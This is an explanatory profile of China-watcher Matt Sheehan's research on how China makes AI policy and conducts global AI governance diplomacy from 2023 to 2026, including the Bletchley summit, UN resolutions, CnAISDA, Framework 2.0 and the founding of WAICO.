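# Matt Sheehan on China's Global AI Governance Diplomacy

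## Who is Matt Sheehan, and what does he study?

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and studies how China makes policy on artificial intelligence. Most of his published work is about what China's domestic AI rules require, who shaped them and why. Since 2023, China has also been active in AI diplomacy. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, presented a short statement of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative, and Chinese officials signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain. In 2026, China and 28 other countries founded an AI organization in Shanghai, and China and the United States began a dialogue on AI. Sheehan studies these moves using analytical tools he developed for domestic regulation.

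### From reporting to policy research

Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the first China correspondent for the World Post, an online publication on world affairs. The favorite stories he lists on his website include one that follows migrant workers on a 39-hour journey at the Lunar New Year and another about a villager who confessed to a murder under torture and spent five years in prison before a court overturned the conviction. After returning from China, he led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute. In 2019 he published *The Transpacific Experiment*, a book about the movement of students, entrepreneurs and ideas between China and California. He reads, writes and speaks Mandarin.

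At Carnegie he co-directs the China AI Initiative with Scott Singer. The Carnegie Endowment's project page, *China AI Initiative*, describes research that draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. The initiative also brings Americans and Chinese together, and Singer runs Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. This makes Sheehan something of a participant in the exchanges he writes about. He spoke on a panel at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, and some of his reporting on Chinese institutions relies on conversations with people in China. These contacts give him information that is not available in documents, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

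### Working backward from the text

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He set it out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the first of three planned papers. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back through ministry documents, state newspapers, academic writing and company reports to its first appearance. Distinctive phrases help a great deal. For example, "algorithmic recommendation", the term in the title of a 2021 regulation on the software that chooses what people see online, first appeared in state media in 2017, during a Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps. From this, Sheehan infers that the regulation originally arose because software had begun to decide which stories people read, and the Party wanted to set the agenda itself.

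In the follow-up paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan traced another clause in the same regulation, which protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, to a 2020 magazine article about the dangers that delivery apps imposed on couriers. The article built on research by Chinese sociologists and went viral, and within a year the outcry had led to legal text. The technology company Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, changed the name of another regulation. People in China had been discussing how to control "deepfakes", but Tencent, which had invested heavily in entertainment and games, published reports promoting a blander term, "deep synthesis", and the 2022 regulation carries that name.

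Sheehan sorts these influences into four layers, which he calls a policy funnel. Events such as the release of ChatGPT raise a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over what to do, and ministries and Party agencies then fight over the draft as they write it. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, so the funnel is more useful as a checklist of influences to look for than as a sequence of steps.

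In a 2025 podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Sheehan said that the biggest American misconception about China and AI is that Xi personally dictates the policy. Xi can stop anything he notices and opposes, but he has no opinion on most technical questions. The 2023 paper gives two reasons to think Xi did not dictate the AI rules. State media did not credit him with directing them, as they often do with policy in other fields, and the rules lack the hard, uncompromising character of policies he did manage closely. Both reasons rely on the absence of signs that he was involved. Tracing phrases provides better evidence, because anyone who reads Chinese can repeat it.

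A larger limit is that nearly all of this evidence comes from domestic rules that an internet regulator drafted before the end of 2023, and diplomacy may work differently. In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that since the generative AI rules of 2023 the Party's top bodies have wanted a more direct role in AI governance, which they now see as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. His claim about the influence of people below Xi is therefore strongest for the details of domestic regulation, and applying it to foreign policy requires separate evidence.

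### Who does what in Beijing

Several bodies compete to make Chinese AI policy, and a foreign reader can easily mistake a document from one of them for the state's settled view. Sheehan wrote a guide to these bodies, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and it has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on AI, which include requirements to register and test models before release. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, published in January 2022, Sheehan already judged that the CAC was in a stronger position than two rivals, a think tank that was developing technical tests and a ministry that preferred ethical guidelines. For most of its history in this field, the CAC has cared mainly about political content. Its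 interests have widened lately, and in 2025 two organizations under it published a catalog of AI risks that gives significant space to extreme ones such as loss of human control. The CAC is close to China's top leadership because it also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. It has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds major research projects. It was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI plan. A committee of its experts wrote the 2021 ethical norms, and their language about keeping AI under human control reappears in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The ministry became less involved in domestic regulation after a 2023 reorganization, and people there now compare it to the White House science office.

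China's Foreign Ministry leads the country's AI diplomacy. It headed the Chinese delegation at AI talks with the United States in 2024, and its Department of Arms Control now coordinates AI affairs across the ministry. The ministry does not write the rules that Chinese companies must follow, which matters when its diplomats discuss model testing with foreigners.

The top Party leadership sits above all of these: Xi, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, and the Party commissions that oversee each field. These leaders set the direction and approve important decisions but seldom work on regulatory details. Ministries formally belong to the government, but Sheehan stresses that real political power lies with the Party, which acts through reporting lines and its own committees inside state bodies.

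The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, has also become important to AI policy. After ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, China's leadership apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though nobody announced this. As evidence, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, note that the NDRC signed the 2023 regulation on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese system. Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works, or how well, and he describes parts of his guide as informed speculation. An independent guide, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, lists the same main agencies along with the Chinese military. It finds similar confusion in Washington, where no single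 institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models.

Sheehan sees a recurring problem for foreigners. The Chinese officials best prepared to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often have little experience or interest in doing so.

### The double meaning of *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, where English has both "safety" and "security". "AI anquan" can mean an AI system escaping human control, hackers breaking into a model, or a chatbot producing politically forbidden text. Sheehan told Colville that when Party leaders used the word about AI in the past, they mostly meant political stability and content control. By 2024 some official documents seemed to use it for catastrophic risks as well.

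Translation can change what a Chinese policy appears to call for. In July 2024, the Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, and its decision included a clause on AI anquan. The Party's English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan suggests a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official wording could express a general wish for oversight, while the direct translation sounds like an instruction to build a regulatory regime. If a translator renders anquan as "security", the same clause could be read as a plan to improve cyber defenses or tighten censorship.

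Sheehan interprets the clause from the surrounding text. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, while AI-generated content is discussed in a different section. He is confident that the clause is not about censorship. He concludes more tentatively that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

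The censorship point is well supported. It is harder to say which large-scale threats the Party meant. The line just before the clause concerns cybersecurity, and an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but did not name the dangers that Western safety researchers usually discuss. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came closer to those dangers by calling for research into "frontier safety technology", meaning safeguards for the most capable general-purpose models. Sheehan regards the evidence as mixed. Where the context does not show whether anquan means safety or security, he writes "safety/security".

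### Where countries discuss AI rules

Governments discuss AI rules in two main sets of forums. The United States and its allies lead one set, which includes the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China is not a member of either. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the OECD is a larger group of mostly wealthy countries that has published AI principles and encourages others to adopt them.

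The same camp created the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and the UK and the US set up the first ones in 2023. According to Sheehan's guide, foreign experts told China in 2024 that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese agencies spent the late summer and fall debating the idea and competing over who would own the new body. They settled on an association of existing organizations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members include influential laboratories and scholars, but Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association has any power beyond theirs.

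China favors the United Nations, where every country has a seat and developing countries, the chief audience for its AI diplomacy, hold most of the votes. It has sponsored a UN resolution on AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new body in Shanghai, is independent of the UN. But its founding agreement promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

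The AI summits fit in neither set. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones took place in Seoul and Paris. American allies hosted all three, but the UK invited China to the first one. Chinese leaders thought that invitation came at the last minute, and they sent a vice minister of science. For Paris, they received an early invitation at the head-of-state level and sent a vice premier who sits on the Politburo.

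### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- **October 2023:** Xi Jinping presents the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **November 2023:** China, the United States and others sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the UK summit.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
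- **May 2024:** Seoul hosts the second AI summit.
- **July 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts a China-led resolution on capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI.
- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety.
- **November 2024:** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA launches at the Paris summit.
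- **July 2025:** Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposes a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to a government dialogue on AI, according to Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*.
- **July 16, 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement founding WAICO.
- **September 24, 2026:** China's Commerce Ministry says that the two countries have held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
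- **September 26, 2026:** Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports an agreement to hold the next round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents.
- **November 17, 2026:** The November round is still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

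## Why does Sheehan think China joined the global debate on AI safety?

Sheehan thinks China joined because its leaders feared that other countries would write the rules on AI without them, and perhaps also because some had begun to worry about what the most advanced systems could do. The fear of exclusion alone is enough to explain what Chinese diplomats did in 2023, so Sheehan did not treat their diplomacy as proof that leaders were worried about advanced AI. He looked for that proof in what scientists and Party bodies were doing inside China.

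### Xi's statement of principles

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the British summit. He did so in his keynote speech at the Belt and Road Forum on October 18, 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven short paragraphs of proposals in its full text. One covers much of what a Western safety researcher would look for. It proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk and asks developers to make their systems more predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Another calls for joint work to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI.

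Much of the rest is about who may build AI and who makes the rules. China says every country should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but this is a complaint about US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington had tightened them the day before Xi spoke. China also wants developing countries to have a greater voice and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

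Sihao Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces the complaint to a paper on AI ethics that the Foreign Ministry submitted in Geneva in 2022, before the Initiative. Most of that paper could have come from an American organization, but the ministry also used it to denounce the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. By 2023 China was more open about sovereignty and access to AI, and more specific about managing risk. Huang thought the overlap with British and American ideas on testing left some room for cooperation. The text of the Initiative therefore supports reading it as either a safety document or a protest against American policy.

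### What happened at Bletchley

China's invitation to the UK summit was controversial in Britain. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed it in September 2023, soon after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. According to HuffPost UK, Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the governing party, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak refused, and in a speech the week before the summit he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

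China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the summit. On November 1 he shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Reuters quoted him as saying that China was willing to talk with all sides about AI safety, and that large and small countries alike have "equal rights to develop and use AI". RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that he also called for a testing and assessment system and for a "people-centred approach". Nearly all of this came from the Initiative, some of it almost word for word. Beijing had written the Initiative for wider purposes than discussing the dangers of frontier AI, which was why the British had called the summit.

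China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because people fail to keep the models in line with human intentions. But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) requires very little of its signatories, with no inspections and no limits on what anyone may build. They resolved to study the risks together and to write their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".

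On the second day, Britain held a meeting for participants it called "like-minded" and did not list China among them. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and British officials declined to explain. The next day, China's science ministry said that he had been there, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on that day's discussion of testing, lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These governments planned to work together on testing new models for dangers to national security and society. Even if Wu was at the meeting, China had joined the general declaration but not the group that planned to do the testing.

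### The seat at the table

Sheehan set out his interpretation in his August 2024 article, which also discusses the Third Plenum. Party leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. The slogan is hard to use as evidence of concern about AI safety because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". A clearer sign was the call for human control of AI in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, since safety researchers worry about losing that control. The phrase carried little political weight at the time, however, because a single ministry had issued the norms and they were not binding.

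Sheehan argues that the Initiative gave these words more authority, because in it the Party's top leadership endorsed a principle that came from one ministry's advisers.

The phrase's promotion is easy to verify, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi understood the phrase to mean. In the Initiative, it shares a sentence with demands for accurate data and explainable systems, and the text does not describe an AI system that escapes its operators. A leader could approve the phrase simply because nobody would object to it.

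Sheehan is careful about what he infers from China's next step, signing the Bletchley declaration. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being cut out of international AI governance. Signing ensured that Beijing "didn't lose its seat at the proverbial table", whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text. The signature is poor evidence of China's motive, because a government frightened of AI and one that only wanted to be present when others discussed the rules would both have signed. The British guest list for the second day suggests that the fear of exclusion was reasonable.

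### Looking for evidence at home

Sheehan therefore asked whether the concern also existed in places where it would not impress foreigners. He found it first among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, coauthored a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They considered a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humans, and concluded that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Similar arguments were already common abroad, but the paper mattered to Sheehan because Gao had taught the Politburo's study session on AI in 2018.

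Andrew Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field, during a long career in the United States, and returned in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020 and became much more insistent in 2023. That October, he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. The paper called for large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another coauthor was Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes what Yao said about advanced AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2024: "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

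Chinese scientists did not all agree. At the same conference, Gao described artificial general intelligence as distant. Most of the technical safety research came from universities, with relatively little from the leading AI companies.

Sheehan gives weight to the scientists because academics advise the government more directly in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. But the government may not heed their advice, and when Colville asked what the Party's leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know". Xi had sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation, and Sheehan thought it plausible that Yao's warnings had reached the top leaders, but he called the evidence circumstantial.

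The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 brought the concern closer to the leadership. Sheehan told Colville that its clause on overseeing AI safety was the first direct reference to AI safety as a matter of public safety in a Party document of that level. The plenum plans China's own economic and social policy, so the clause is hard to explain as a show for foreigners. But it is only one clause, and the Party did not say which risks it meant. Singer and colleagues point out that a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote the *People's Daily* article that came closest to the Western idea of frontier safety, so the article may not have represented the central leadership's view.

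The clause seems to have had some effect on the bureaucracy, mostly through plans and guidance. By early 2025, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, high-level plans for public safety and emergencies mentioned AI safety, and national plans for technical standards referred explicitly to frontier risks. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Later that year a standards body published guidelines for AI emergencies, but AI Safety in China found that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

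### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

In the same 2024 article, Sheehan suggested watching for whether China created a body like the British and American AI safety institutes. That would be a stronger signal than another statement, and the body's mission, leadership and powers would show what the government wanted from it.

China launched such a body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, six months later at the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They found that its main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. They could find no separate staff or budget, while the UK institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website appears to exist only in English. Its English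 name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

The people behind the association, who include Yao and Xue, are a better sign. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it to the world as China's equivalent of the other institutes. In a February 2025 newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu cited the Initiative and China's signature at Bletchley as part of the country's record on future AI risks. At the launch, the association circulated a document calling for warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Singer and colleagues believe these experts are sincerely worried, but think the government backed them mainly to take part in global discussions.

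So Sheehan's indicator appeared, but like the signature at Bletchley, it could be explained by diplomacy. China needed an institute to have any chance of joining the international network, so Beijing had a reason to create one whatever it thought of the risks. An institute with the power to test Chinese models and delay their release would have been much harder to explain that way. The paper by Singer and colleagues is also not a fully independent test of Sheehan's view, because Singer co-directs the China AI Initiative with him and Sheehan commented on drafts.

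A development loosely connected to the association involved Chinese companies more directly. In 2024, firms from several countries pledged at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds for their models, but only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later released a domestic set of commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as China adopting an international idea because it suits Chinese interests. The signatures don't show how the companies will behave when a commitment becomes expensive to keep.

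### Framework 2.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the catalog of nearly thirty risks that two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025, is better evidence of concern within China. Leading laboratories, universities and companies helped write it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that it contains much more about catastrophic dangers than the first version, published a year earlier.

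One new warning is that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists. The drafters' proposed countermeasures include keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they want people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and they suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also discuss the risk from open models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies release many of these, so China's own industry was helping to create this risk. The proposed remedy is limited to better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

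The evidence is mixed on whether the framework was mainly for foreigners, which would make it one more piece of diplomacy. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says the first version was issued to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the CAC released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China promoted a different and vaguer plan for using AI throughout the economy.

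Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience was domestic. Their best argument is that Chinese officials went on to use it to organize work at home, which they would not have needed to do if it were only for show. Four months after the first version, one of the bodies behind it drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, the same body invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

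The framework is not binding. China's binding AI rules have mainly served to control political content, and the labeling standards address that older concern too. Sheehan and Singer do not know how the Party ranks the risks on the list, and they judge that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. That balance may change, since they argued in July 2025 that Chinese AI policy swings between control and growth as the country's view of its own technological and economic position changes.

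### Drexel's objection

Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a more skeptical interpretation just after Bletchley. In an interview for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), he acknowledged that Chinese officials might be worried about advanced AI. But he thought that talking about safety might help Beijing in other ways, at least by buying it time to develop its own AI. He also suspected that Yao and his Chinese coauthors had cleared their October 2023 paper with officials in advance, because the authorities do not usually welcome public petitions.

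Drexel also heard the US-China rivalry in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of models, from which China benefits, and his remark about every nation's right to develop AI referred to American chip controls. American diplomats had told Drexel that, in their experience, China "chronically subordinates" shared problems, such as climate change and biological risks, to its contest with the United States.

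Sheehan's evidence gives some reason to doubt that the concern is only a tactic. Gao published his paper in 2021 and Yao began speaking even earlier, well before there was an international summit on AI safety to prepare for. Putting AI safety into a domestic plan and asking Chinese engineers to write standards for it would also have done little to gain time from foreigners. Officials may well have approved Yao's later statements, which would make them less useful as independent evidence but would also mean that officials were willing to let a famous scientist warn of extinction.

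Sheehan's evidence does not answer the point about subordination, and he partly agrees with it. In the 2024 article he wrote that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about safety, and he quoted a Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A government can be sincerely worried about a danger and still put it second. Evidence that China does not put safety second would be a case in which it gave up something significant for safety, such as holding back a strong model while American companies released theirs. Nothing in the Initiative, the plenum decision, the association or the framework is such a case. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), he writes that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a risk "very seriously", though he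 thinks detailed talks can show whether they have studied it.

An episode in September 2026 fits both men's views. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for pacing (deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models for safety) and for tighter chip controls on China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed his essay as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War script". The official reaction was almost entirely about how Amodei had treated China and hardly addressed whether slowing down was a good idea. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond these statements to Chinese media and conversations with people in AI policy, and found more skepticism than outright rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential people said privately that they were increasingly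 concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

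## How does Sheehan see China's rivalry with US-led AI governance?

Sheehan sees China competing with the United States for the support of countries that have no leading AI companies. Chinese leaders offer to help these countries build AI and imply that Washington wants to hold them back. He thinks this pitch has changed little since 2023. He is unsure how well it is working and suspects that China will deliver less than it promises. The competition matters to Beijing because Party leaders treat AI governance as a question of national power and geopolitical position. He told Colville that until 2023 they had seen it mainly as a way to manage public opinion.

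### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. Both resolutions are non-binding, cover only civilian AI, and passed without a vote.

The American resolution came first, on March 21. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is largely about safeguards. It encourages risk testing before release, ways for users to report faults and misuse, and labels for AI-generated content. Its strongest passage calls on countries to stop using AI that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also lists many ways to help developing countries, including funding, training and better internet connections. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution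 on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative told the Assembly that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text.

*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Chinese-led resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on July 1, is almost entirely about help for developing countries. In it, member states encourage richer countries to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase, which is also in the American text, leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The Chinese text also borrows most of the American definition of trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights, but drops the reference to privacy. It has no provisions on testing models before release or labeling their output.

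The two drafts started with different supporters. The American draft had 55 sponsors when it was tabled, mostly US allies and partners but also Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. China sponsored it only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg (2024), and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called China's sponsorship a rare diplomatic victory for the United States. The first sponsors of China's draft included Cuba, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were on both early lists, so at least some developing countries saw no need to choose. The American resolution ended up with 123 sponsors and the Chinese one with more than 140.

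Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. At the same press conference, he attacked a planned American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu said American policy did not foster an inclusive one. Because the United States had supported the resolution, China could immediately use its wording to criticize American policy. The American mission said the negotiations had made the Chinese text serve the approach the United States set out in March.

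China got less than it wanted on the role of the UN. Fu said one purpose of the resolution was to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the adopted text supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation.

Sheehan does not appear to have commented on the American resolution, and he mentions the Chinese one only as part of a group of documents on capacity building.

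### From a proposal to an organization

China moved from stating principles to proposing institutions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO there. The thirteen-point plan covered safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the WAICO proposal contained few practical details.

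Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, thinks the plan is part of a larger change. China used to gain influence abroad mostly by exporting networks and surveillance equipment, along with the technical standards they relied on. Now it is also trying to change norms and institutions. American policy has given it more room to do so. The Trump administration's AI plan included little on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and in early 2026 the administration left two international groups that worked on online freedom and cybersecurity skills.

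Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement on July 16, 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States and EU countries did not sign. Washington has brought its own partners into Pax Silica, a technology initiative that aims to reduce their reliance on China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and later called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

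Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, to create a fair environment for developing it, to narrow the gap between countries, and to address its risks. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, supporting open-source work, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. They do not include testing advanced models, so WAICO is not an international version of the British or American AI safety institutes.

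Any country may apply to join WAICO. A council of all members decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Members pay annual contributions, and the council may also accept money from companies and individuals. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, which allows WAICO to start quickly but could leave it very small. With three members, two would be enough for a valid meeting.

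China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, making China the first founding member to do so. By then there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The growth from 29 in under four months suggests that the offer has some appeal, though signing requires very little of a government.

### Sheehan's notes on Xi's speech

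Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. It was his first in-person appearance there and his most detailed discussion of AI so far. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) published the full English translation of the speech with 29 notes, which he called a first draft.

Sheehan summarizes Xi's message to other countries as an offer from an "open, cooperative partner" to help them build their own capabilities. He finds the implicit contrast with the United States very clear. He reads Xi's opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI as a dig at Washington. Xi also warned against "new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan connects this to the Party's account of China's past, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and became an easy victim for foreign powers. Xi mentioned the United States directly only once, in his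 opening, when he credited an American workshop with introducing the concept of AI. Sheehan doubts Xi would have included this friendly reference if relations had been more openly hostile.

Sheehan treats WAICO as the culmination of several years of promises about capacity building. He notes that China worked hard to present WAICO as supporting the UN rather than replacing it. He does not predict how much influence it will have.

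Xi made three new pledges. China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years. It will develop centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Sheehan checked the Chinese wording of the first pledge and concluded that it probably means 5,000 people, not 5,000 courses. That would be about a thousand people a year for the whole developing world, which is modest unless the training is long and advanced.

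Sheehan suspects China will follow through less on its AI diplomacy than on the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building infrastructure abroad, because its economy has slowed and government revenue has shrunk. He says he could be wrong, and his view may be too pessimistic, since training courses and free models cost far less than ports and railways. But others share his doubt, including the technology analyst Kyle Chan, who wrote that China's AI diplomacy does not "have much substance", according to Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*.

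Sheehan thinks the speech also matters inside China, because officials and researchers will cite Xi's words for their own purposes. If a ministry is fighting over a regulation, or a laboratory is applying for a large grant, it helps to tie the proposal directly to something Xi said, even if Xi does not know about the proposal. Officials and researchers then compete over what his words mean.

Near the end of the speech, Xi called for constantly refining measures to prevent "loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Sheehan warns that Chinese officials also use the phrase for industrial systems that go wrong. Even so, he found it a striking way to close a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign businesses, and he thinks it could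 be a "big boost" to people in China who work on keeping AI under human control. A statement Xi made partly to impress foreigners could therefore affect policy at home.

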